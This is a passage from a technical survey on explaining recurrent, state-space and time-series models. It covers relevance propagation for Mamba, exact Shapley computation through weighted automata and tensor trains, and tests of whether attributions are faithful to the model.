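Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted relevance propagation to this architecture. They started from the gradient multiplied by the input and looked for operations that break conservation. The recurrence breaks it because the matrices depend on the input and so add terms to the gradient. MambaLRP treats the matrices as constants, which gives their relevance to the signal. The gate that multiplies each layer's output also breaks conservation. For a product such as 3 × 2 = 6, the gradient multiplied by the input assigns 6 to each factor, or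 12 in total, so MambaLRP halves both. The activation function SiLU, which multiplies a value by a logistic function of itself, needs a similar correction. To apply the method, the analyst marks a few quantities as constants in the code and runs an ordinary gradient calculation.

MambaLRP was tested on an image model by altering the picture in two orders, one starting with the least relevant parts and the other with the most relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves. MambaLRP scored 4.72, the best attention-based method 2.68, and integrated gradients 1.22. Removing MambaLRP's rule for the recurrence lowered its score to 0.14, while removing the rule for the gate instead lowered it to 4.02.

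The equal-shares rule worked well at Mamba's output gate but was close to random for LSTMs. Researchers choose these rules by hand for each architecture and check them by experiment, so a rule that works for one network may fail for another.

More recent work unrolls the recurrence directly. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits a Mamba layer's output at each position into contributions from individual tokens (words or word fragments). *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) does this for VideoMamba, which cuts each video frame into patches and scans them in both directions. It computes each patch's exact contribution to the state that the classifier uses, then estimates how much that contribution changes the score for the predicted class. READ needs no backward pass, and if it discards each block's data before moving to the next, it uses 0.06 GB of extra memory, compared with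 7 GB for a fast version of MambaLRP.

The contributions are exact only within a block. READ estimates how a contribution passes through the later blocks, so its attributions don't add up exactly to the final score. Trędowicz and colleagues also keep only the 96 channels with the largest weights in each block and suppress patches on which the blocks disagree. For whole frames, these adjustments improved the results on one dataset and worsened them on another.

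Information also fades in VideoMamba's backward scan, which reads the first frame last, so that frame has faded least when the classifier uses the state. Among 300 clips from the Kinetics-400 collection of human actions, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67% and READ in 28%, compared with 6% expected by chance. MambaLRP also strongly favoured the early frames on pure noise. Trędowicz and colleagues treat this preference as a bias in the explanation, but the fading occurs in the model itself, so the model may really depend more on the first frame.

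They tested how well each method predicts the effect of restoring and removing parts of a video, where higher scores are better. The results do not settle this question.

| Dataset | MambaLRP, whole frames | READ, whole frames | MambaLRP, single patches | READ, single patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.474 | 0.390 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.547 | 0.452 |
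| COIN | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.610 | 0.547 |

READ favoured the first frame no more often than chance on Something-Something v2 (clips of people handling objects) and COIN (instructional videos). For whole frames, MambaLRP did better on Something-Something v2 and READ did better on COIN, so removing the bias toward the first frame did not consistently improve the results. For single patches, MambaLRP did better everywhere.

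An experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues also shows how much the treatment of gates matters. They ran the model on one clip with the output-gate values from another. The model then predicted the class it had given the clip that supplied the gates in 88% of pairs on one dataset and 92% on another. When they instead transferred the quantities that control the recurrence, this happened in at most 2% of pairs. Each dataset had only 40 pairs, but the difference is very large. READ treats the output gate as a fixed weight, so an input that affects the prediction by setting this gate gets no credit for that effect, like the moneybag.

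Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give gates credit for what they changed. Their method explains the difference between the model's output on the real input and on a reference input. If a gate goes from $g^0$ to $g$ and a signal from $s^0$ to $s$, the rule for the product is

$$R_g = s^0 \Delta g + \tfrac12\,\Delta g\,\Delta s, \qquad R_s = g^0 \Delta s + \tfrac12\,\Delta g\,\Delta s,$$

where $\Delta g = g - g^0$ and $\Delta s = s - s^0$. These are the Shapley values of a game in which the gate and the signal are the only players. If the gate has the same value in both runs, the signal gets everything, as in the signal-takes-all rule. If an event opened the gate, the gate gets a share and can pass it back to that event. In the reset example with zeros as the reference, the gate goes from 1 to 0 and the old state from 0 to 4. The rule gives the state 4 − 2 = 2 and the gate −2, which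 are the flat Shapley values from the first table. The analyst gets the same attributions as before, along with the step at which the two inputs met.

This agreement holds for a single product, but Kakati and Puhan point out that the result across a whole network is not a set of Shapley values. They tested the method on VMamba, which scans images in four directions. The method did better than MambaLRP and integrated gradients when the test replaced pixels with the mean colour, but only about as well as MambaLRP when the replacements were blurred. They also found that the attributions for parts of the network add up exactly but don't predict what happens when someone alters those parts, so conservation checks the arithmetic without proving that an attribution is right.

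### Models built so that each step's share is visible

All these tracing methods need the model's weights and internal values. A hospital that receives only a risk score from a supplier can't use these methods, whereas KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP work with the scores alone. A team that trains its own model can also design it so that the output is a sum over time steps.

NeuroView-RNN does this with a small change to an ordinary recurrent network. Most such networks classify a sequence from the last hidden state. Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, feed all the hidden states into one linear classifier, so the score for a class is

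$$F(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_t),$$

where $v_t$ contains the weights for step $t$ and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each term is the exact share of one hidden state.

A hidden state's share of the score can include the effects of earlier readings, so it may not match the share of the reading at that step. In the running example, readings of 8, 0, 0 and 4 produce states of 8, 4, 2 and 5. If every weight is 1, the score is 19, and steps 2 and 3 get 4 and 2 of it, although their readings were zero. Tracing the states back to the readings gives 15 to the first reading and 4 to the last. The shares in NeuroView-RNN show at which steps the classifier used the hidden state, but the analyst still has to trace that state back to the inputs.

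Barberan and colleagues mostly examined the average weight at each step, which is the same for every input and so can't explain an individual prediction. They tested these weights on a dataset with 24 steps by setting the steps with the highest weights to zero. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 72.7% with one step zeroed and to 43.9% with five, but rose to 89.5% with ten. They attribute the rise to zeroing steps with negative weights.

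The design often improved predictions. On a dataset of wine measurements, all three versions reached 100%, compared with at most 63% for ordinary recurrent networks and 80% for networks that average their hidden states. On film reviews of varying length, it was one to two percentage points worse than an ordinary GRU. Every step has its own weights, so all sequences must have the same length, and the team had to pad short reviews with zeros. The classifier also needs many more weights, about 1.5 million for a series of 2,844 steps with 128 hidden units and four classes, compared with 512 if it used only the last state.

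TimeSliver avoids the problem of hidden states that mix the past by having no recurrence. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, build it from short overlapping segments of the series:

1. A convolution turns each segment $k$ into a list of learned features, $Q_{kj}$.
2. The model sorts each variable's values into bins, such as low, medium and high, and records how often each bin occurs in the segment, $Z_{ki}$.
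3. It multiplies every bin frequency by every feature and adds up the products over all segments: $P_{ij} = \sum_k Z_{ki} Q_{kj}$.
4. A linear layer computes the class scores from $P$.

Since the last two steps only add and weight, the score for a class is a sum over segments, apart from a constant:

$$F(X) = \sum_k \Bigl[\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}\Bigr].$$

The bracket is the exact share of segment $k$. The published attributions modify it by separating positive from negative terms and dividing each term by the largest one with the same sign in any segment. The largest term of each sign then gets the full weight $|w_{ij}|$, however small it was, so the scores no longer add up to the prediction. An analyst who needs them to add up can use the brackets instead.

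Adding up over segments also discards their order. A series with its segments rearranged would give the same $P$ and the same prediction. To account for order, Pandey and colleagues add a positional encoding to the input of the convolution on datasets where this improves accuracy. The exact share of a segment then depends on both its position and its values, but the explanation doesn't show how much each contributes.

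On 26 public datasets, TimeSliver had an average accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 74.3% for the next best model, so the readable design did not make predictions worse on average. On four artificial datasets, its attributions identified the relevant time steps with an AUPRC between 0.94 and 0.99. Integrated gradients scored between 0.36 and 0.73, and KernelSHAP was barely better than random. However, most of the competing methods were used to explain an ordinary convolutional network instead, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the explanation methods and how much from the networks.

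The advantage was much smaller on real data, where the team kept only the top-ranked steps, retrained several networks on them and measured the area under the accuracy curve. TimeSliver scored 84.0 on sleep recordings and 93.9 on machine faults, while integrated gradients scored 83.2 and 93.7. The gap was wider on animal sounds, where TimeSliver scored 74.3 and integrated gradients scored 63.7, below the 67.9 for random attributions.

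## Computing exact Shapley values from the sequential structure

Some models have a recurrence simple enough for an analyst to compute exact Shapley values without sampling. The Shapley formula sums over exponentially many coalitions, but a program can often compute the sum without enumerating them.

### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model forecasts a series from its own last $W$ readings:

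$$\hat y_t = \alpha + \sum_{w=1}^{W} \beta_w\, y_{t-w}.$$

Villani and colleagues show that the Shapley value of each reading is its coefficient times its distance from the replacement value $y^*_{t-w}$. The proof takes three lines. For any coalition $S$ without the reading at lag $w$,

$$\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= \alpha + \sum_{s \in S} \beta_s\, y_{t-s} + \sum_{s \notin S} \beta_s\, y^*_{t-s}, \\
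v(S \cup \{w\}) - v(S) &= \beta_w\,(y_{t-w} - y^*_{t-w}), \\
\phi_w &= \beta_w\,(y_{t-w} - y^*_{t-w}).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line follows because the difference is the same for every coalition and the Shapley weights add up to 1.

Suppose a model forecasts heart rate as $8 + 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 0.3\,y_{t-2}$. The latest reading is 90, the one before it is 70, and the replacement value is the average, 80. The forecast is 83 and the base value is 80. The latest reading contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the one before it contributes 0.3 × (−10) = −3. These add up to 3, the difference between the forecast and the base value.

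For a forecast two steps ahead, the model uses its own first forecast as an input. Substituting that forecast gives $12.8 + 0.66\,y_{t-1} + 0.18\,y_{t-2}$, so the contributions become 6.6 and −1.8. The substitution gives all the credit to real readings and so avoids the problem in the emissions model described earlier, whose top-ranked input was its own previous output.

The formula holds for fixed or independent replacement. Conditional replacement would also give a reading credit for predicting the others.

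Villani and colleagues give similar formulas for moving-average models, which forecast from past shocks, the parts of earlier readings that the model did not predict. Their proof replaces each shock with the difference between two neighbouring readings, which is generally wrong. If the forecast is 0.5 times the last shock and the series has mean zero, each shock equals the reading at that step minus half the previous shock. Applying this repeatedly gives the readings, from newest to oldest, the weights 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, whereas the proof's substitution gives only two weights, 0.5 and −0.5. The correct weights are those of the running example with $a = -0.5$, multiplied by 0.5.

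### Carrying the coalitions forward

A weighted automaton reads a sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet and multiplies one matrix per symbol:

$$F(w_1 \dots w_T) = \alpha^\top A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_T}\, \beta.$$

The vector $\alpha$ is the starting state, and $\beta$ converts the final state into the output. The running example fits this form if the state includes a constant 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_{t-1} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ x_t & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a\,h_{t-1} + x_t & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

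Matrix multiplication has a useful property here. Adding up the states of many coalitions and then updating the total gives the same result as updating each state and then adding. A program can therefore merge coalitions as it reads the sequence. It only has to keep coalitions of different sizes apart, because the Shapley weight depends on size. If $V_t[k]$ is the sum of the states over all coalitions that keep $k$ of the first $t$ events, then

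$$V_t[k] = V_{t-1}[k]\,A_t^{\text{replaced}} + V_{t-1}[k-1]\,A_t^{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose a fraud score rises by 1 at each login and doubles at each change of settings. For the sequence login, settings change, login, the score goes from 1 to 2 to 3. Replacing an event with "nothing happened" leaves the score unchanged. To find the Shapley value of the settings change, the program reads the sequence once with the change kept and once with it replaced, counting only the logins toward coalition size. The table shows the run with the change kept. Each entry gives the sum of the scores, followed by the number of coalitions in the sum.

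| Logins kept | After first login | After settings change | After second login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| 1 | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) |
| 2 | – | – | 3 (1) |

The 3 in the middle row is the sum of two scores, 2 for the coalition with only the first login and 1 for the coalition with only the second. With the settings change replaced, the final sums are 0, 2 and 2, so the differences are 0, 1 and 1. The Shapley weights for these sizes are ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓, which gives the settings change a value of ½. The same procedure gives 1.5 to the first login, whose contribution the settings change doubles, and 1 to the second.

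With only three events, there is no saving. With 50 events, the two runs take about 5,000 vector updates for each event, or 250,000 for all of them, compared with $10^{15}$ coalitions.

The players here are whole steps. If the $D$ variables at each step are separate players, every step has $2^D$ versions of its matrix, which the program can sum in groups, one for each number of variables kept. This is practical for ten variables but not for 62, unless the variables' effects on the matrix can also be separated.

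The merging fails when the update is nonlinear in the state. For example, if two coalitions have states of −1 and 1, applying ReLU to each and then adding gives 1, but adding first and then applying ReLU gives 0.

### What is feasible and what is hard

The replacement values can also come from a probability distribution. A hidden Markov model assumes that an unseen state, such as "stable" or "deteriorating", changes at random from step to step and produces the observations. The probability of a sequence is again a product of matrices, so a program can carry the model and the distribution forward together. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) use this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* to prove that Shapley values with fixed or independent replacement can be computed in polynomial time for weighted automata. The computation grows as a power of the sequence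 length, the alphabet size and the sizes of the two models, instead of doubling with every step.

Conditional replacement is harder, and the table shows where it becomes intractable. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

| Distribution of the data | Fixed or independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Steps independent of one another | polynomial | polynomial |
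| Markov chain | polynomial | polynomial |
| A finite set of recorded sequences | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Hidden Markov model | polynomial | #P-hard |

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives the result for conditional replacement under Markov chains, in which each step depends only on the one before. Conditioning requires dividing by the probability of the kept values. In a Markov chain, that probability is a product with one factor for each gap between kept values, so its reciprocal is also a product and can be computed step by step along the sequence. In a hidden Markov model, the probability is a sum over unseen states, so its reciprocal doesn't factor in this way.

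Marzouk and colleagues prove that global Shapley values, which average an input's Shapley value over the whole distribution, can also be computed in polynomial time for fixed and independent replacement. But with independent replacement from the same distribution, the average prediction equals the base value, so the global values sum to zero across the inputs. This makes them a poor measure of overall importance.

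For recurrent networks with ReLU units and a yes-or-no output, computing exact Shapley values with independent replacement is NP-hard, even when the steps are independent of one another. The proof uses the fact that Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the base value. If all sequences are equally likely, the base value is the share of sequences for which the network outputs yes. Exact Shapley values would therefore reveal whether any such sequence exists, which is NP-hard to determine for these networks.

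Using a single fixed replacement sequence doesn't make exact Shapley values easy to compute. A recurrent network can add up weighted votes and output yes if the total reaches a quota. With votes of 4, 4 and 1 and a quota of 8, the last voter never makes a difference and gets a Shapley value of zero. With a quota of 9, all three votes are needed and each voter gets ⅓. Deciding whether a voter never makes a difference is coNP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely. This construction is hard only when the votes have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, a program can keep a count for each possible total as it goes through the voters.

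Both theorems concern exact values in the worst case. They don't rule out good estimates from sampling, and they don't cover LSTMs or GRUs.

### Tensor trains and narrow networks

A tensor train works like a weighted automaton, except that the matrices for a symbol can change with position. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that exact Shapley values with independent replacement take polynomial time to compute when both the model and the data distribution are tensor trains. For general tensor networks, which can connect their parts in any pattern, the problem is #P-hard. The calculation stays small for tensor trains because they link each step to the next in a chain, which flattening ignores.

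They express the Shapley weights as a third tensor train, which tracks the player being explained and the size of the coalition. The published weights count the explained player in the coalition, so the weight of the full coalition contains (−1)!, which is undefined. Counting only the other players, as in the login example, corrects the weights without changing the conclusions about running time.

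The calculation can also run in parallel, because a product of matrices gives the same result however the factors are grouped. For eight steps, a computer can multiply four neighbouring pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A sequence of 1,000 steps needs only ten rounds. But the number of processors required grows with the fifth power of the sequence length. For 50 steps it is about 300 million, before counting the sizes of the model and the distribution. The step-by-step method is far more practical at that length, with its quarter of a million vector updates.

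The paper extends these results to decision trees, tree ensembles that predict a number, and recurrent networks without nonlinear functions. It also covers binarized neural networks, which are feed-forward networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. For these, width (the number of neurons in a layer) matters more than depth (the number of layers).

Each neuron in a binarized network switches on when at least $R$ of its inputs agree with its weights. A program that reads the window from left to right can keep one counter for each first-layer neuron and stop counting at $R$. With $W$ neurons, the counters have on the order of $R^W$ combinations. For $R = 10$, that is 1,000 combinations for three neurons and $10^{20}$ for twenty. The later layers depend only on which first-layer neurons are on, so a table with $2^W$ rows can replace them all. Limiting the depth instead of the width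 doesn't help, because a single wide hidden layer can represent a logical formula with one neuron per clause, and computing exact Shapley values is then #P-hard.

### Which trained models qualify

The exact method requires an update that is linear in the old state, but the update can depend on the current input in any way:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t).$$

Exponential smoothing, linear state-space models and the gated example from the previous section all have this form. A single selective state-space layer also has it if its matrices depend only on the current input. A full Mamba model doesn't, because the nonlinear functions between its layers act on states that already mix several steps.

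The output must also be linear in the final state. If a model turns a score into a probability with a logistic function, the analyst can explain the score instead. The method can handle numerical readings despite its finite alphabet, because with a fixed replacement value each step has only two possible matrices, one for the real reading and one for the replacement. With several background windows, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each window and average the results.

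LSTMs and GRUs would have to be converted first. According to *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020), an exact conversion exists only if the model's Hankel matrix has finite rank. This matrix has a row for every beginning of a sequence and a column for every ending, and each entry is the model's output on the two joined. The rank is the number of states the automaton needs. The running example has rank 2, because the beginning affects the output only through one number. The rank is always finite for windows of fixed length, but it can be far too large to use.

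In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) extracted approximate automata from trained networks. The automata were accurate and ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, but most of the networks had been trained to imitate randomly generated automata. On a task with nested brackets, which no weighted automaton can represent fully, the approximation worked only up to a certain depth. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) report that exact learning methods don't scale to language and that scalable methods lose precision. They propose ways to fill in missing transitions.

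The loss of fidelity also affects the explanation. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, prove that if a substitute model's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's on every coalition, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the original's. In the earlier example of 50 equal readings, each share was 0.02. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of that, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.001. The substitute must be this close to the original even on off-distribution windows, so a close match on real test sequences is not enough.

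Their own tests show that the substitute can fit well on average and still miss important inputs. On artificial functions of 50 or 100 inputs, of which only a tenth mattered, the method found between 64% and 98% of the important ones. In the 64% case, the substitute had an $R^2$ of 0.90. The results were better for a small network that predicts diabetes progression from ten inputs, where the attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the exact values. One fit with about 250 model calls served 100 similar predictions, but with only ten inputs, the analyst could run all 1,024 coalitions. Heidari and colleagues warn that the method can work poorly when activations saturate or the function changes abruptly. LSTM gates often saturate and change abruptly.

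Nobody seems to have used these exact algorithms to explain a large recurrent network trained on real data. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* contains only proofs, and Heidari and colleagues did not test any sequence models. An analyst who converts a network to an automaton should run both on the same random coalitions before trusting the attributions. This measures the typical difference between their outputs, although the largest difference could be greater.

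## Testing whether the explanation matches the model

Even an exact Shapley value can misrepresent a model if the players or the replacement values don't suit the question, and most methods only approximate it. An analyst can use five checks to look for a mismatch between the explanation and the model. The first takes a few minutes and needs no trained network, and a method that fails it is not worth testing further.

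### A model with a known answer

The safest starting point is a model written by hand, because its use of time is then beyond doubt. The one below has a trigger $u$ and a decoy $w$ in a window of ten steps. Its hidden state stores the last four trigger readings, and the output is the oldest of them:

$$h_t = (u_t,\, u_{t-1},\, u_{t-2},\, u_{t-3}), \qquad F(X) = u_7.$$

The trigger readings are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoy follows the trigger with a two-step delay, $w_t = 0.8\,u_{t-2} + \text{noise}$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. The model does not use the decoy. In the test window, $u_7$ and $w_9$ are both 1 and the other 18 cells are 0, which is the mean of each variable. The decoy comes later than the trigger, so a method that favours recent readings will tend to pick the decoy.

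The two cells have the same correlation as the two-step series in the section on replacement values, so the expected attributions are the same.

| Replacement rule | Trigger, $u_7$ | Decoy, $w_9$ | Every other cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Conditional, one at a time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The steps that wrongly receive credit usually indicate the cause of the error. Credit on the decoy under independent replacement suggests that the correlation got into the replacement values. Credit on the trigger's last three readings suggests a bias towards recent steps, and credit on steps 6 and 8 is typical of sliding segments. FIT will return zeros because it measures only effects within the same step. WinIT will also return zeros if its window covers fewer than four steps.

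This model is linear, so KernelSHAP recovers the exact values from any sample that determines its coefficients. To test for sampling errors as well, the analyst can change the output to $u_7 u_{10}$ and set $u_{10}$ to 1. Under independent replacement, each of the two readings should then get ½ and the decoy 0. Without nonzero targets like these, a method that always returned zero would pass the test.

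Most published tests instead train a network on artificial data and compare the saliency map with the cells that carry the signal, as the 2020 benchmark did. *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides a Python package for such tests. But the network may have learned to use other cells. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which introduces an interpretable classifier, provides an example. Its artificial series have 128 steps and four variables, and patterns of 16 steps define the class. Some datasets also contain a decoy, a weak offset along the whole of one variable, which the answer key leaves unmarked. The offset differs between classes, so a network can legitimately use it, and the test would then penalise a correct explanation.

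Passing the test on the hand-written model shows that the code, the background data and the settings work together. It gives little evidence of how well the method works on an LSTM whose gates saturate, or on a network that behaves erratically on unrealistic windows.

### Masking the highly rated cells

In the next check, the analyst replaces the highest-ranked cells, runs the trained model again and measures the change in the output. The analyst then does the same with randomly chosen cells. If replacing those changes the output just as much, the ranking has failed.

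*NVExplain* includes a test of this kind for forecasting models. It replaces the top-ranked past steps with each variable's average and reports how often the forecast changes enough to pass.

| Dataset | Random | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical transformer | 13.9% | 21.8% | 83.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Exchange rates | 17.3% | 13.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% | 88.9% |
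| Influenza | 17.0% | 15.6% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 67.1% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 54.2% | 48.5% | 64.8% | 96.3% |

Attention weights did worse than randomly chosen time steps on two datasets. TimeSHAP did better than integrated gradients on two datasets and worse on the other two, so the time-aware method had no general advantage over the flat one.

A small change in the output after masking doesn't always mean the ranking is bad, because neighbouring readings can leak the removed information. In a series where neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, a reading's two neighbours account for 78% of its variance. A model that averages several readings, or takes the highest, gets much the same information from the neighbours, though a model that reads only the masked cell will still react fully. Leakage is worse when the analyst retrains the model after masking, since the new model can learn to rely on the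 neighbours.

Leung and colleagues compared three masking rules that deal with leakage by also masking later readings of the same variable:

| Rule | How far the masking extends |
|---|---|
| END | to the end of the window |
| STD | until the real value has moved by more than one standard deviation |
| STD-BAL | as in STD, working down the ranking until a fixed number of cells is gone |

END favours methods that mark early readings. In a 48-hour hospital record, marking a reading at hour 5 masks 44 readings, while marking one at hour 47 masks two. Integrated gradients mostly marked late hours, and under END its top 50 readings lowered the mortality model's AUROC by only 0.020. Three methods that remove inputs, including FIT, lowered it by 0.066 to 0.073. Gradient methods ranked differently against these three under the other rules. WinIT still lowered AUROC the most, but the drop shrank from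 0.099 with END to 0.076 with STD. Analysts should therefore try at least two rules, including one that masks the same number of cells for every method.

The choice of replacement values can also favour one method. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built a forecaster that selects 14–20% of the observations and treats the rest as if they followed the usual seasonal pattern. Their masking test replaces deleted observations with the same seasonal pattern, so it treats missing inputs as the forecaster does. In this test, the forecaster's built-in explanations beat gradient and occlusion methods that selected equally many observations. The unselected observations still affect the forecast, because the model computes each variable's level and spread from the whole window.

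A ranking of time steps can do well on a masking test without picking out the right steps. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, trained two convolutional networks on eight artificial datasets of 150 steps. Both classes contained the same kind of pattern, but it was stronger or longer in one class. Three flat methods (gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion) located the pattern better in that class in seven of the eight datasets. A masking score, which compared removing the top-ranked steps with removing the bottom-ranked ones, was better for the other class in six. Across single windows, the rank correlation between the location and masking scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

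One possible reason is that the classifier has a default answer for heavily altered windows. If the default is class 1, a class 1 window keeps its prediction whichever steps the analyst masks, and even a perfect ranking scores near zero. The answer key may also be wrong. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may detect a change of level from its edges alone, although the key marks the whole stretch. Reporting masking scores separately for each predicted class would at least reveal a default answer.

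### Contributions that cancel

Masking many cells at once can also make a worse ranking look better, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose four cells contribute +0.5, −0.5, +0.1 and +0.1 to a score. Masking the two strongest cells leaves the score unchanged, while masking the two weakest changes it by 0.2.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this has distorted research on time series. They masked 10% of the cells in records from MIMIC-III, the hospital database, and counted how many of a GRU's mortality predictions stayed the same. When they ranked cells by the absolute size of their integrated gradients, 97.4% of the predictions were unchanged. When they ranked the same attributions with their signs kept, so that the masked cells all pushed in the same direction, only 85.5% were unchanged. That beat three recent methods designed for time series, the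 best of which left 93.0% unchanged.

Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), masks the cells one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl\lVert F(X_k) - F(X_{k+1}) \bigr\rVert_1,$$

where $X_k$ is the window without the $k$ cells that have the largest absolute attributions. The bars add up the changes in all class probabilities, so with two classes every change counts twice. In the four-cell example, with a single score as the output, the two strongest cells now get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the two weakest get 0.2. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-ranked cells first, and there a small total is better.

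Jang and colleagues also changed integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, the usual path shrinks the whole window towards zero at once. The shape of the series stays intact along the way, so the method never sees what happens when a reading no longer fits its neighbours, and the shrunken windows may be unlike any real data. TIMING instead keeps random stretches of the window at their real values:

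1. For each point on the path, draw 50 stretches of 10 to 48 steps, each in one variable. They may overlap.
2. Leave the cells in those stretches unchanged and scale all the others by $\alpha$.
3. Compute the gradient, and discard it for the cells that kept their real values.
4. Average the remaining gradients for each cell and multiply by the cell's value.

In symbols, with a random grid $B$ that has a 0 for every kept cell and a 1 for every scaled one,

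$$\phi_{t,d} = x_{t,d}\;\mathbb{E}_B\!\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(\alpha\,B \odot X + (1-B)\odot X\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\Big|\; B_{t,d} = 1\right].$$

Each point on the path needs only one random grid, so the method takes 0.04 seconds per record, about as long as ordinary integrated gradients. For a record of 48 hours and 32 variables, the default settings keep the real values in roughly 60% of the cells at each point.

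TIMING's attributions no longer add up to the prediction. For the product $x_1 x_2$ with actual values of 1, each input gets ½ if both shrink together, but $x_1$ gets 1 if it shrinks while $x_2$ stays at 1. When each case occurs half the time, both inputs get ¾ on average, so the total is 1.5 although the prediction is 1. For two redundant inputs, as in $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, the prediction is also 1, but the same calculation gives ¼ each and a total of ½. TIMING therefore gives more credit to readings that work together and less to readings that can replace one another.

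The table shows results for the hospital model with zeros as replacement values. GradientSHAP is a sampled version of expected gradients. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn a mask for each window, as Dynamask does.

| Method | CPD, 50 cells (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged after masking 20% at once (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% |
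| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 97.5% |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.2% |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 98.9% |
| FIT | 0.015 | 99.1% |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% |

TIMING had the highest CPD of 14 methods, but ordinary integrated gradients came second and beat all the others designed for time series. ContraLSP was last by one measure and first by the other. The results also differ sharply from those of Leung and colleagues, although both teams explained a GRU with one layer of 200 units that predicted deaths from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. WinIT came first and integrated gradients last in the earlier study, but here integrated gradients scored 17 times as high as WinIT. The methods were nearly the same in both studies, but they were scored differently. Leung and colleagues masked all the later readings of a variable and measured the loss of accuracy, while the TIMING study masked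 single cells and added up every movement of the prediction.

TIMING's lead over integrated gradients is less certain than its first place suggests. On the hospital data, the difference of 0.024 is about the size of the standard error. Half of that difference comes from keeping random cells real and half from keeping whole stretches real. When Jang and colleagues replaced 10% of the cells with averages instead of zeros, TIMING and GradientSHAP tied at 0.250, and integrated gradients reached 0.243. The lead was much larger on simulated boiler faults (1.578 against 0.752 with zeros, and 1.259 against 0.759 with averages). It also held for a convolutional network (1.173 against 0.925) and, narrowly, for a transformer (0.109 against 0.103). Part of the lead may come from TIMING's similarity to the test, since TIMING computes its gradients on partly real windows and CPD removes a few cells from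 an otherwise real window.

TIMING did not score highest on artificial data with an answer key. In one test its recall, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.43, compared with 0.85 for ContraLSP, and its precision was also lower. Jang and colleagues reply that the network may not use the cells marked in the key, which is a good reason to write the test model by hand.

Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate CPD by alternating positive and negative cells. Suppose four cells contribute +3, +3, −3 and −3 to a total score of 0, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 0.5. Masking the cells in that order moves the probability by a total of 1.0. Alternating positive and negative cells moves it by 1.8, because the score stays closer to 0, where the curve is steepest. CPD also ignores signs, so a method that got every sign wrong would get the same CPD.

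It is therefore best to report the net change along with CPD. If CPD is large and the net change is small, opposite effects are likely. The analyst can then mask the positive and negative cells separately. Masking the positive cells should lower the output, and masking the negative cells should raise it. If this doesn't happen, the signs are wrong.

### Sliding the window by one step

Models that monitor a patient or a machine make a new prediction at every time step, using a window that overlaps the previous one. If the explanation attributes an alarm at noon to a drop in blood pressure but assigns that drop no importance a minute later, the nurse needs to know whether the model's use of the drop changed or only the explanation did.

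The attribution need not stay the same. In the running example with $a = 0.5$, each step forward halves a reading's contribution. In the trigger model above, the contribution correctly drops from 1 to 0, because after one step the model reads a different cell. The analyst should therefore replace the whole event in both windows and measure how much each output changes. Suppose the event's attribution falls from 0.30 to 0.05. If replacing it changes the two outputs by 0.28 and 0.27, the explanation is unstable. If the second change is instead close to 0.05, the attribution fell because the model now depends less on the event.

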